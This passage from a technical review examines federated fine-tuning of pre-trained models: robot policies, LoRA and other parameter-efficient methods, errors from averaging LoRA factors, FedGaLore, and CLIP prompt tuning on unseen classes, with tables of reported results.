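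One of their findings resembles the robot result. With total computation held constant, accuracy on a new picture style in PACS was best with only 10 rounds of communication. Fewer rounds mean longer local training between averages, which should increase client drift from the pooled optimum, yet accuracy on new data improved. Like Duan and colleagues, they suspect that this is implicit regularization. The effect has limits, because accuracy fell from 90% to as low as 10% when they increased the number of clients from 1 to 200 in a test on three datasets.

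The benchmark covers federated training in general and doesn't isolate the effect of pre-trained weights. Most other matched comparisons, including *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* and the medical benchmark *Med-MMFL* (2026), use test examples from the same datasets as the training examples. In *Med-MMFL*, pooled training beat the best of several federated methods by 0.8 points on brain-tumour scans, 7.6 points on chest X-rays and 3.2 points on a task that combines several kinds of patient data. Because pooled training was compared with only the best federated method, these gaps may understate the disadvantage of federated training.

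### Does stronger pre-training protect a federated model?

The three robot policies had seen very different amounts of robot data before fine-tuning, and Duan and colleagues think this explains why federation worked better for some than for others. A policy with less pre-training has to change more to learn the new tasks, so the clients' models move further apart and their average works less well. In the table, positive numbers show how many percentage points better the federated policy did than the pooled one.

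| Policy | Robot data in pre-training | Difference without shift | Average difference under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Over 10,000 hours | +0.5 | +4.1 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Thousands of hours, including simulation and human video | −5.75 | −0.1 |
| SmolVLA | About 100 hours | −14.75 | −4.4 |

The three policies fall in the predicted order, but that would happen by chance one time in six. The pooled baselines also came from different sources, only the action head of GR00T was trained, and SmolVLA is much smaller than the other two. Size could matter by itself, since *FedYolo* (2023) compared federated and pooled training of pre-trained transformers and found that larger models were less affected by differences between clients.

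There is better evidence that averaging caused much of SmolVLA's loss. When each client kept its own action head and shared only the rest of the model, success on the clients' own tasks averaged 85.75%, compared with 75.25% for the fully shared policy. However, the shared part scored zero without a client's own head, so this approach would not help a new site that has no demonstrations.

The idea that pre-training helps federated models in particular goes back to two papers from the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations. *On the Importance and Applicability of Pre-Training for Federated Learning* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2023) found that starting from pre-trained rather than random weights narrowed the gap between pooled and federated accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 9.0 points to 2.5. On photographs of plants and animals divided by location, a more realistic split, the gap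 fell from 32.0 points to 12.3. The other paper, *Where to Begin?*, found that pre-training also let clients train longer between averages without lowering final accuracy.

The papers appear to disagree about why, but both findings can hold. *Where to Begin?* found that clients' updates pointed in more similar directions when training started from pre-trained weights. Chen and colleagues found that clients' models still lost accuracy on the overall test set during local training, so they concluded that pre-training did not reduce client drift. With pre-training, however, averaging the models recovered more of that accuracy, and the result depended less on how much weight each client got. Two clients' updates may have much in common even if each makes the model worse at labels that client lacks.

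*Where to Begin?* also measured how sharply the loss curves at the starting weights. On CIFAR-10, the largest curvature was 4,843 for random weights and 662 for pre-trained ones, about a seventh as much. The earlier example with one weight and two clients shows why lower curvature could help. With ten local steps, the model settled at 6.1, while the pooled optimum was 9. Dividing both clients' curvatures by seven moves the model to 8.5, because neither client gets close to its own optimum before the server averages their weights.

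How well pre-training suits the task seems to matter, as does the amount. On chest X-rays, Chen and colleagues got 68.9% with a federated model that started from random weights, 69.1% with one pre-trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, and 74.8% with one pre-trained on computer-generated fractal patterns. Of the three policies tested on physical robots, π0.5 had the most robot data, but its federated version still fell far behind once the arms differed.

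Neither of the 2023 papers tested models on shifted data. *Initialization Matters* has since studied the effect of pre-training theoretically in simple two-layer networks, but it too is about the damage from differences between clients. A smaller gap between federated and pooled training on familiar data doesn't guarantee robustness, because the pooled model may itself have lost robustness, as some heavily pre-trained models did in experiments by Hwang and colleagues.

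Pre-training also affected how well the robot policies worked with LoRA, which limits how much each client can change the model. These are success rates without any shift, all after federated fine-tuning:

| Policy | Without LoRA | With LoRA | Upload per round without LoRA | Upload per round with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.50% | 97.50% | 7.24 GB | 0.24 GB |
| GR00T N1.7 | 91.00% | 87.00% | 3.24 GB | 0.77 GB |
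| SmolVLA | 75.25% | 55.25% | 0.81 GB | 0.08 GB |

LoRA didn't lower π0.5's final success, but it lowered SmolVLA's by 20 points, which fits the idea that a weakly pre-trained policy needs larger changes than LoRA allows. LoRA also slowed training. π0.5 lagged about 20 rounds behind full fine-tuning before catching up, while SmolVLA needed 160 rounds to reach a level it had passed by round 60 without LoRA. Duan and colleagues tested only the policies trained without LoRA on LIBERO-PRO, so their study can't show whether smaller changes to the weights preserve more robustness.

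## Do parameter-efficient methods lose more or less robustness than full fine-tuning?

In the experiment by Du and colleagues, BitFit lost about as much accuracy on shifted data as full fine-tuning when clients' labels became very uneven, while LoRA, adapters and prefix tuning lost about twice as much. These larger losses may have occurred because the head failed to train, rather than because the encoder was damaged. Most later work on parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) in federations measures accuracy only on data like the clients' own, so it provides little evidence about robustness.

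### Four methods on shifted reviews

The table gives accuracy in per cent for models trained on Amazon reviews with plain FedAvg, without the correction that Du and colleagues propose.

| Test set | α | BitFit | Prefix tuning | Adapters | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (in-distribution) | 10 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.4 | 89.5 |
| | 1 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.8 | 91.5 |
| | 0.1 | 89.8 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 86.8 |
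| DynaSent | 10 | 45.1 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 42.0 |
| | 1 | 40.0 | 40.9 | 38.9 | 36.0 |
| | 0.1 | 41.2 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.5 |
| SemEval | 10 | 49.4 | 48.7 | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| | 1 | 39.9 | 42.2 | 40.2 | 38.8 |
| | 0.1 | 42.4 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 36.6 |
| SST | 10 | 73.0 | 73.9 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| | 1 | 60.4 | 64.5 | 62.7 | 59.4 |
| | 0.1 | 60.2 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 43.2 |

At α = 10, the choice of method hardly matters. Averaged over the three shifted sets, the four methods score between 54.3% and 55.8%, and full fine-tuning scores 55.0%. At α = 1, prefix tuning is the best of the four on every shifted set and LoRA is the worst. At α = 0.1, BitFit is the best on all three and prefix tuning ties for last. Because the ranking changes this much and each setting has only one reported score, these results are weak evidence for preferring any of the methods.

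Du and colleagues highlight that BitFit beat full fine-tuning on the shifted sets at α = 0.1, by 3.3 points on DynaSent, 2.0 on SemEval and 0.2 on SST. But its lead on DynaSent was also 3.3 points at α = 10, so uneven clients did not create it. Between α = 10 and α = 0.1, the average on the shifted sets fell by 7.9 points for BitFit and 8.9 for full fine-tuning. That 1-point difference is too small to interpret without repeated runs.

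The other three methods fell by 17 to 20 points. Prefix tuning and adapters scored the same as a model that gives every text the same label, so these falls probably reflect a collapse in training. The learning rate is one possible cause. Du and colleagues took their settings from the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, whose default is α = 1, and a rate that works there may be too high for clients with only one or two labels. These scores don't show whether a lower rate would have prevented all three falls.

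### Does robustness depend on how much clients send?

Du and colleagues report an inverse correlation between robustness and communication efficiency at high heterogeneity. Their own example contradicts this, because BitFit cuts communication more than prefix tuning (190-fold versus 12-fold) and also scores higher on SST (60.2% versus 37.4%). Later in the preprint, they reverse the two savings, reporting 12-fold for BitFit and 190-fold for prefix tuning.

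The preprint's parameter figures for prefix tuning are also inconsistent, with a count of 1,031,424 but a share of 8.27%. The share is almost certainly right, because the count is missing its last digit.

The printed parameter count can be checked against the code of OpenDelta, the library Du and colleagues used for PEFT. By default, OpenDelta creates six prefix positions and generates their vectors with a small network 512 units wide. For RoBERTa-base, this module has 9,721,344 weights. Adding the 592,899 weights of the three-class head gives 10,314,243. The printed count, 1,031,424, is the first seven digits of that total. The full total is 8.27% of the model, so the 12-fold saving is correct.

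With that correction, the counts are as follows. The third column subtracts the head, which every method trains in full.

| Method | Trained parameters | Outside the head | Saving over full fine-tuning | SST, α = 1 | SST, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 657,411 | 64,512 | 190× | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| LoRA | 887,811 | 294,912 | 140× | 59.4% | 43.2% |
| Adapters | 1,496,643 | 903,744 | 83× | 62.7% | 37.4% |
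| Prefix tuning | 10,314,243 | 9,721,344 | 12× | 64.5% | 37.4% |

How much a method sends has no consistent link to how well it does. Among the parameter-efficient methods, those that send less do better at α = 0.1, but the order is nearly reversed at α = 1. Full fine-tuning, which sends far more than any of them, scored 60.0% at α = 0.1, level with BitFit.

Upload size is also a poor measure of how much a method can change the encoder. The head makes up 90% of what a BitFit client sends and 67% of what a LoRA client sends. Prefix tuning's 9.7 million weights produce only 110,592 values for the encoder to use (two vectors of 768 values at each of six positions in each of 12 layers), which is fewer than the number of parameters LoRA trains. Anyone who links robustness to the number of trained parameters would have to specify which of these counts matters.

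### Accuracy on the clients' own tasks

On in-distribution data, there is better evidence that PEFT suffers more from federation. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. They searched for good settings for each method and task, set α to 1 and ran everything five times. These are the averages they report:

| Method | Pooled | Federated | Loss (points) |
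|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 83.6 | 83.1 | 0.5 |
| Adapters | 84.7 | 82.4 | 2.3 |
| LoRA | 84.4 | 81.0 | 3.4 |
| Prefix tuning | 82.2 | 78.4 | 3.8 |
| BitFit | 82.6 | 77.8 | 4.8 |

Zhang and colleagues found that adapters and LoRA beat full fine-tuning on pooled data and fell behind it only in federated training. PEFT methods also lost more performance than full fine-tuning when α fell from 1 to 0.1, and they suggest that a federated model needs more trainable parameters when client data is very uneven.

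Other features of the federation also matter. In a run with only ten clients, all reporting in every round, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on three of the tasks, where it had trailed by 3.2 points in the standard set-up. BitFit still trailed by about 6 points. Each client also had ten times as much data in this run, so either the extra data or the smaller, fully participating set of clients could explain why LoRA caught up.

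BitFit came last here but was the best PEFT method at α = 0.1 in Du and colleagues' experiment, even on Amazon reviews. There is also no consensus in the wider literature that PEFT is worse in federated settings. *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* (2024) cites studies, some with non-IID clients, in which federated PEFT beat federated full fine-tuning.

### Averaging the two LoRA factors

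Averaging client models on a server can introduce an error specific to LoRA. Each client's correction to a weight matrix is a product, $B_kA_k$, and the server would ideally average these products. FedIT, the simplest federated LoRA method, instead averages the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately and multiplies the results, which generally gives a different matrix.

Take two equally large clients with rank-one corrections:

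$$B_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\; A_1=(1,\,0),\qquad B_2=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\; A_2=(0,\,1).$$

Client 1 strengthens the response to the first input, and client 2 strengthens the response to the second. The average of their corrections and the product of their averaged factors are

$$\frac{B_1A_1+B_2A_2}{2}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar B\bar A=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

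For the input (1, 0), the correct average adds (0.5, 0) to the layer's output, whereas the averaged factors add (0.25, 0.25). For the input (1, −1), the averaged factors add nothing. The cross terms $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$ cause these errors, because they combine one client's factor with the other's and match nothing either client learned.

With client weights $p_k = n_k/n$, the general error is

$$\sum_k p_kB_kA_k-\bar B\bar A=\sum_k p_k\,(B_k-\bar B)(A_k-\bar A).$$

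The error disappears if all clients have the same $A$ or the same $B$, and it tends to grow as both matrices differ more between clients. Differences between clients can therefore harm LoRA through an error that does not arise when a server averages full weight matrices. Adapters also apply two trained matrices in sequence, so averaging them causes a related error.

Correct averaging can also require a LoRA module of higher rank. In the example, the correct average has rank two, so a rank-one module cannot hold it. The distance between $\bar B\bar A$ and the correct average is 0.5 (the square root of the summed squared differences), and no rank-one matrix is closer, so a server that must send back a rank-one correction can't do better here than FedIT.

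### Repairs to federated LoRA

FFA-LoRA freezes $A$ at its starting value and trains only $B$. This makes averaging exact but limits what clients can learn. If the frozen $A$ in the example were (1, 0), client 2 could not make its correction, which acts only on the second input.

RoLoRA, from *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA* (2025), alternates between training $A$ and training $B$, so the clients always share one of the factors. For linear regression with rank-one corrections, the paper proves that this converges exponentially fast to the best shared solution, while the fixed factor limits FFA-LoRA. "Robust" in the title refers to holding up with fewer trained parameters and more clients. The tests include GLUE, commonsense reasoning, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. HumanEval has no training set, so the training data comes from a different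 source, but the test does not compare accuracy before and after a controlled shift.

A server can also average the products exactly. FLoRA stacks the clients' factors side by side, which in the example gives the correct rank-two matrix. But the rank grows with the number of clients, so combining rank-8 corrections from ten clients gives a correction of rank up to 80. FlexLoRA averages the products, then uses a singular value decomposition to find the closest matrix of the original rank.

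Jeon, Her and colleagues (2026) point out in *FedPA-LoRA* that exact averaging can disrupt the clients' next round of training. Many pairs of factors have the same product, so the factors a server reconstructs may differ greatly from those a client was training. With three clients and RoBERTa-large, FlexLoRA had a smaller averaging error than FedIT but changed the clients' factors much more between rounds. FedPA-LoRA lets clients keep their own factors and penalizes the distance between each client's product and the server's. Its largest reported gain, when clients use different ranks, is 6.82 points of average GLUE accuracy on the clients' own tasks.

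Such disruption may explain why exact averaging does not reliably help. *ILoRA* (Zhou and Shang, 2025) compared federated LoRA methods on DomainNet, whose images come in six styles. FedIT averaged 73.0% with one pre-trained vision transformer and 80.4% with another. FLoRA removes FedIT's averaging error but scored lower, at 68.8% and 78.7%, so something other than that error did more harm in this comparison.

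Zhou and Shang focus on the initial values of LoRA's factors. LoRA normally begins with a random $A$ and a zero $B$, so clients that draw their own random $A$ start training in different subspaces. ILoRA computes both initial factors from a QR decomposition of the pre-trained weights, which all clients share. (A server could also broadcast one random $A$, as Zhang and colleagues did with all their starting parameters.) In later rounds, the server averages the clients' products $BA$ exactly, applies another QR decomposition and keeps the leading part. ILoRA can also correct each client's gradients for drift, much as SCAFFOLD does.

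With both parts, ILoRA scored 73.9% and 81.8% on DomainNet, about one point more than FedIT. A QR decomposition is a questionable way to compress the averaged correction, because the part it keeps depends on the order of the matrix's columns. If the average were a diagonal matrix with entries 0.1 and 1, reducing it to one dimension with QR would keep the 0.1, whereas a singular value decomposition would keep the 1.

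Other methods change what clients share. FedRot-LoRA rotates each client's factors before averaging so that they align better across clients. The rotation leaves the product of each client's factors unchanged. In LoRA-FAIR, the server adjusts the averaged factors to bring their product closer to the average of the clients' products, and also limits how far the next round's starting point moves. FedSA-LoRA averages only $A$ and leaves each $B$ with its client. That can suit clients who want personal models, but a hospital outside the federation would receive an incomplete update, without a $B$.

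Zhou and Shang report DomainNet accuracy for each style, but their main experiments don't hold any style out of training. The dataset would easily support such a test, since clients could train on five styles and the server could test the resulting model on the sixth.

### FedGaLore and its two mismatches

*Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, a February 2026 preprint, gives the fullest explanation of why LoRA might do worse than full fine-tuning in federated learning. It identifies two causes and proposes FedGaLore, a method meant to remove both.

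The preprint calls one cause update-space mismatch: each client's correction has rank at most $r$, but the average of these corrections can have a much higher rank. It argues geometrically that matrices close to rank $r$ make up a vanishing share of the space of all matrices, so even small disagreements between clients push the average away from them. The argument doesn't show that leaving the low-rank set lowers accuracy. Full fine-tuning routinely produces high-rank updates, yet the preprint finds it more stable.

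A preprint's experiment with a vision transformer and handwritten digits divided unevenly among clients gives more direct support. The experiment mixed the weights of two clients' models in varying proportions and measured the loss of each mixture. The loss rose more for models trained with LoRA than for fully fine-tuned ones, so averaging LoRA models is more likely to produce a model with high loss.

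The other cause is optimizer-state mismatch. AdamW, the usual optimizer for LoRA and a variant of Adam, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. Clients with different data build up different averages, and most federated LoRA methods never reconcile them. The preprint bounds how far this can push a client away from the path of a pooled optimizer:

$$\eta\left(\frac{\delta_m}{(1-\beta_1)\sqrt{\epsilon}}+\frac{G\,\delta_v}{(1-\beta_2)\,\epsilon^{3/2}}\right).$$

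Here $\eta$ is the step size, $G$ is an upper limit on the size of the gradients, and $\delta_m$ and $\delta_v$ are the largest errors in the two running averages at the start of a round. The decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and the small constant $\epsilon$ are optimizer settings. With the common values $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, the factor multiplying $G\delta_v$ inside the brackets is $10^{15}$. This makes the bound useless for predicting distance, but it suggests that errors in the squared-gradient average deserve the most attention.

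FedGaLore replaces LoRA's factors with GaLore. Each client computes the full gradient of a weight matrix, projects it onto $r$ directions, runs AdamW in that smaller space, and applies the step directly to the weights. The directions first come from the gradients and are later random, generated by all clients from the same seed.

Each client uploads its low-rank update and a compressed average of its squared gradients, which makes the upload about 50% larger than with LoRA alone. The server averages the updates with FedAvg. It then uses a statistical method called AJIVE to separate the part of the squared-gradient averages that the clients share from the part specific to each, and sends the shared part back as the starting state for the next round.

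### Results against full fine-tuning

The preprint compares IID clients with uneven clients (α = 0.5). The language-understanding and image experiments use 50 clients, five of which report each round, and the mathematics experiments use four clients, all of which report every round. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, first with IID clients and then with uneven ones.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | FedIT | FedGaLore |
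|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 83.6 → 83.0 | 71.2 → 65.4 | 83.9 → 83.1 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 94.6 → 94.0 | 88.1 → 83.7 | 94.8 → 93.9 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 89.7 → 83.0 | 82.3 → 76.9 | 89.8 → 88.2 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 84.4 → 82.1 | 78.9 → 72.4 | 84.3 → 82.5 |
| DomainNet clip art | 82.3 → 78.9 | 80.1 → 74.2 | 81.9 → 78.2 |
| DomainNet paintings | 79.2 → 75.8 | 77.5 → 70.8 | 78.8 → 75.1 |
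| DomainNet infographics | 54.3 → 48.5 | 52.8 → 45.9 | 53.8 → 47.6 |
| DomainNet quick drawings | 71.0 → 67.2 | 69.4 → 62.8 | 70.5 → 66.4 |
| DomainNet sketches | 78.3 → 74.1 | 76.2 → 69.1 | 77.9 → 73.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35.0 → 32.3 | 31.3 → 28.2 | 44.9 → 41.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 4.5 → 4.1 | 4.7 → 4.0 | 5.7 → 5.1 |

When clients differ, FedGaLore scores within one point of full fine-tuning on three of the four language tasks and all five image styles. It scores 5.2 points higher on MRPC, but that test has only about 400 examples. On GSM8K it scores almost 10 points higher whether or not the clients differ, so that lead cannot come from better handling of differences and is more likely due to the optimizer or its settings. "Full fine-tuning" is also narrower in this experiment than elsewhere, because it updates only the weight matrices that LoRA would modify.

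On clip art, removing the synchronization of optimizer states lowered accuracy with uneven clients from 78.2% to 71.3% but hardly changed accuracy with IID clients. This is good evidence that optimizer states matter for GaLore-style training, but it is less clear how much of ordinary LoRA's deficit they explain.

The deficit may be exaggerated. Full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base on SST-2 scored 94.0% both in Zhang and colleagues' experiments at α = 1 and in the 2026 preprint at α = 0.5. Plain federated LoRA scored 93.6% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but FedIT, which averages the factors in the same way, scored 83.7% in the preprint and only 88.1% even with IID clients. Zhang and colleagues searched for good settings for every method and task, while the preprint used each method's original optimizer where it could and otherwise matched the learning rates. LoRA is more sensitive to its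 learning rate than full fine-tuning is, according to work by Biderman and colleagues that *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews, so tuning may account for much of the 10-point difference.

The preprint uses "robustness" to mean a small drop in performance between IID and uneven clients, not accuracy on a new source. It describes no held-out DomainNet style in its main experiments. The mathematics models trained on MetaMathQA, whose questions are mostly rewritten from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, so the mathematics tests also stay close to the training data. A method can do well by this measure and still lose accuracy on new sources, as full fine-tuning did in Du and colleagues' experiment.

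### Do fewer trained parameters mean less forgetting?

PEFT freezes most of a model's weights, which is the usual reason for expecting it to forget less and be more robust than full fine-tuning. Linear probing, the extreme case, supports this argument because it beat full fine-tuning on most of Kumar and colleagues' out-of-distribution (OOD) tests. But PEFT, unlike linear probing, still changes the encoder's features, and freezing the original weights does not limit how far those features move.

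LoRA can even change features that full fine-tuning would leave unchanged. Suppose a layer computes $x_1 + x_2$, every training example has $x_2 = 0$, and fitting the data requires raising the weight on $x_1$ from 1 to 1.2. Full fine-tuning changes only that weight, because the gradient for the weight on $x_2$ is zero. LoRA adds a correction $b\,(a_1, a_2)$, where $b$ starts at zero and $a_1$ and $a_2$ start at random values, say 0.6 and −0.8. If $a_1$ stays near its starting value, $b$ has to reach about 0.33. The weight on $x_2$ then falls from 1 to 0.73, which has no effect on the training outputs. If $a_2$ were 0.8, the weight would rise to 1.27, so the effect on new data depends partly on chance.

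The biases that BitFit trains add the same constant to a layer's output for every text, whatever its source, so they can easily push all predictions towards one class.

LoRA's limited capacity can also limit how much a model learns. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites Biderman and colleagues' finding that, on pooled data, LoRA with ranks of 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model in instruction tuning and continued pre-training. Raising the rank to 256 closed the gap only for instruction tuning. Capturing 90% of the variance in full fine-tuning's updates took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA module. A smaller update may preserve more of the old model, but these results show only that it learns less. In federated training, Duan and colleagues saw the same limitation in their less extensively pre-trained robot policies.

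Whether the protection outweighs the lost learning is a question for OOD tests, and few federated PEFT studies run them outside the special case of prompt tuning for CLIP. *FedCoT* (2025), which proposes a way to train language models to reason step by step in a federation, is one that does. It tests its models on three biomedical question sets from outside the training distribution:

| Method | GPQA (biomedical) | MedBullets | MedXpertQA |
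|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning baseline | 7.69% | 23.05% | 2.76% |
| FedIT | 17.44% | 44.16% | 5.11% |
| FedCoT | 25.60% | 46.80% | 8.30% |

FedIT beat the reasoning baseline on all three sets, so federated LoRA can improve accuracy on new sources. The size of the gain is hard to interpret because some of it may come from learning to answer in the expected form. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would get 25%, and scores of 8% and 17% suggest that the models often failed to give a usable answer. The comparison also leaves out full fine-tuning, so it can't show whether LoRA kept more or less of the original model's robustness.

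## What happens to vision-language models on unseen classes and domains?

Federated fine-tuning can make a vision-language model worse at recognising classes that no client has. In one experiment with prompt tuning, this loss grew from 5 to 34 percentage points as the clients' data became less similar. The model, CLIP, can classify images without fine-tuning, so its untuned accuracy is a direct baseline. The evidence on new visual domains is much weaker, because most studies test on domains that some client trained on. An example of a new domain would be sketches when every client has photographs.

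### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has two encoders. One turns an image $x$ into a vector $v$, and the other turns a description of each class $c$, such as "a photo of a dog", into a vector $t_c$. CLIP compares the image with every description by cosine similarity and converts the similarities into probabilities:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(v, t_c)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(v, t_j)/\tau)}.$$

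The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the probabilities respond to differences in similarity. Suppose $\tau = 0.01$ and an image has a similarity of 0.28 to "a photo of a cat", 0.25 to "a photo of a dog" and 0.20 to "a photo of a car". CLIP gives "cat" a probability of 95%. If fine-tuning raised the similarity for "dog" to 0.27, the answer would still be "cat", but its probability would fall to 73%.

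The text vectors act as the classification head, so a user can add a class by writing another description. "Unseen" means only that a class was absent from fine-tuning, and CLIP's pre-training data may well have included captioned images of it.

Text prompt tuning for CLIP replaces the words "a photo of a" with trainable vectors. PromptFL trains these vectors with plain FedAvg. Both encoders stay frozen, so PromptFL cannot distort image features, and any drop in accuracy on unseen classes must come from the text side. Clients fit the prompt to the classes they have, and no training example shows how the new prompt affects the descriptions of other classes.

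A fine-tuned model may fail to recognise new classes, misclassify familiar classes in a new visual domain, or be poorly calibrated, with predictions that are correct less often than its confidence scores imply. These failures need separate tests because a model can pass one test and fail another.

### Classes that no client has

*Decoupled Training with Local Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in Federated Learning* (Ma, Cheng and Xu, 2026) splits the classes of nine image datasets into a training group and a test-only group. It divides the training images among five clients either evenly (IID), by a Dirichlet draw, or so that no two clients share a class. The clients have 16 images per class in one set of runs and all the training images in the other. The table gives average accuracy on the unseen classes in per cent. FedDTL is the method Ma and colleagues propose.

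| Clients' data | Untuned CLIP | PromptFL, 16 images per class | FedDTL, 16 images per class | PromptFL, all images | FedDTL, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 82.12 | 80.52 | 82.53 | 77.39 | 79.72 |
| α = 0.5 | 82.12 | 79.76 | 83.25 | 66.48 | 79.23 |
| α = 0.3 | 82.12 | 80.06 | 83.61 | 63.06 | 79.87 |
| α = 0.1 | 82.12 | 76.09 | 82.64 | 57.98 | 76.59 |
| No shared classes | 81.99 | 79.84 | 83.01 | 48.48 | 77.72 |

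When PromptFL is trained on all the images, its accuracy on unseen classes falls at every step towards more uneven clients. Between IID clients and α = 0.5, it fell by 10.9 points, while accuracy on the training classes fell by only 2.4 points, from 87.3% to 84.9%, and stayed above untuned CLIP's 79.8%. Du and colleagues reported the same pattern for text and attributed it to "skewed features". If that means the features of the inputs, their explanation cannot apply here, because the image encoder is frozen.

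In the most extreme split, where clients shared no classes, PromptFL scored only 63.0% on the classes they had trained on, nearly 17 points below untuned CLIP. Its 48.5% on unseen classes is therefore a poor measure of robustness, because the model did badly on the trained classes too.

The damage also depends on how much data the clients use. With 16 images per class, PromptFL lost between 1.6 and 6.0 points on unseen classes, with no steady trend as heterogeneity increased. For the same number of passes over the data, more images mean more local updates, so client drift could explain much of the difference between the two settings. Drift can't explain all of it, because the loss with IID clients also grew from 1.6 to 4.7 points with more data. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on pooled data, so the 4.7-point loss could come from fine-tuning itself or from averaging.

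Other methods scored differently from PromptFL on unseen classes in the hardest setting. FedMaPLe, which puts trainable prompts in both encoders, scored 69.4%, 21 points more than PromptFL but still well below untuned CLIP. Methods that focus on each client's own data scored lowest, at 40% and 45%.

### Reinforcement learning on the clients

One of FedDTL's two changes to ordinary federated training is to split the training between clients and server. Clients train LoRA corrections in the image encoder and upload them along with a feature vector for each image. The server averages the corrections, uses the uploaded vectors to train the text encoder, and sends every client the same set of text vectors. This gives all clients a common target, but it weakens privacy because vectors computed from individual private images leave the clients. Ma and colleagues tried adding noise to these vectors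 and found little change in accuracy.

The other change replaces supervised training with reinforcement learning after an initial period. For each image, the client adds small random noise to the image's features three times and classifies each version. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The client then computes an advantage for each attempt,

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

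and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Two correct answers and one wrong one give advantages of 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. A further penalty keeps the model's predictions close to those of a reference model, whose weights are halfway between the finished supervised model and the latest shared one.

In reinforcement learning, if all three attempts at an image are correct, none is better than the group's average, so the rewards for that image don't change the model. Supervised training keeps raising the probability of a correct answer, even from 95% towards 100%. This may be why reinforcement learning disturbs the rest of the model less.

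Ma and colleagues compared FedDTL with plain federated LoRA on seven of the datasets, adding one change at a time. With IID clients, replacing ordinary local training with the two-stage version, which includes reinforcement learning, raised accuracy on unseen classes by 5.7 points with 16 images per class and by 6.1 points with all the images. When clients shared no classes, the gains were 5.0 and 5.9 points. The gains barely depend on whether clients differ, which suggests that reinforcement learning counters damage from fine-tuning in general but does little about disagreement between clients. In the hardest setting, two-stage training lowered accuracy on the training classes from 58.1% to 47.9%, and adding the common text vectors then raised it to 90.6%.

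On unseen classes, FedDTL was 0.4 to 1.5 points more accurate than untuned CLIP when trained on 16 images per class, but 2.3 to 5.5 points less accurate when trained on all the images. That loss came with a gain on the training classes, where accuracy rose from about 80% to between 92% and 94%. A hospital that needs only the training classes should therefore use the tuned model, but one that expects new diagnoses might prefer to keep the untuned model for them.

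### Shared and personal adapters

Abdisarabshali, Nadimi and colleagues (2026), in *BLEND*, tested unseen classes under even stronger label skew. They divided 16 images per class among ten clients at α = 0.01 and repeated the experiment on ten datasets with three random seeds. BLEND inserts adapters in both encoders, which the server averages as usual. Each client also keeps a personal adapter that changes the image vector just before its comparison with the text. The final image vector is 91% the shared version and 9% the personal one. (Weight interpolation, which researchers first tested on CLIP, mixes weights instead of features.)

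Eighty percent of the training loss applies to the shared vector alone. Without that part of the loss, the shared adapters would learn to work only in combination with the personal adapter and would move towards each client's data.

On average, BLEND scored 74.62% on unseen classes and untuned CLIP scored 73.85%. Plain FedAvg fell below untuned CLIP, with 73.14% when clients trained adapters in both encoders and 69.95% when they trained prompts (PromptFL). BLEND's advantage over the untuned model is uneven, though:

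| Dataset | Untuned CLIP | BLEND | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 69.87 | 76.50 | +6.63 |
| DTD (textures) | 58.94 | 64.32 | +5.38 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 75.18 | 78.20 | +3.02 |
| Food101 | 90.67 | 91.25 | +0.58 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 33.05 | 33.24 | +0.19 |
| Oxford Pets | 96.81 | 96.99 | +0.18 |
| Caltech (everyday objects) | 94.21 | 94.01 | −0.20 |
| Flowers | 76.74 | 75.21 | −1.53 |
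| ImageNet | 68.08 | 66.31 | −1.77 |
| Stanford Cars | 74.94 | 70.20 | −4.74 |

Without satellite images and textures, the average gain of 0.8 points becomes a loss of 0.5. Fine-tuning plausibly helps where images look unlike typical captioned photographs, because training on some satellite classes teaches the model about satellite images in general. Training on car models offers less of this general benefit because CLIP already recognizes cars. To identify an unseen car model, CLIP must link its name to its appearance, and training on other car models can only disturb that link.

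BLEND's average accuracy on clients' own data rose from 68.2% to 92.9%, but this gain is easy to overrate because many clients have very few classes at α = 0.01. Two competing methods, FedPHA and FedOTP, scored 100% on clients' own satellite images. FedOTP's average accuracy on unseen classes was only 32.6%.

A new client would have no personal adapter, but it could still use the shared adapters. In experiments by Abdisarabshali and colleagues, the shared adapters alone did better than untuned CLIP on unseen classes.

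### New visual domains

Two studies from 2025 propose prompts for clients whose images come from different domains, but only one tests on a domain that no client has.

*FedDEAP* (Zheng, Ju and colleagues, 2025) gave each of four clients all the training images from one domain, such as photographs or cartoons, and tested the result on other images from the same four domains. Its server averages a shared prompt meant to capture the classes, while each client keeps a second prompt for its own domain.

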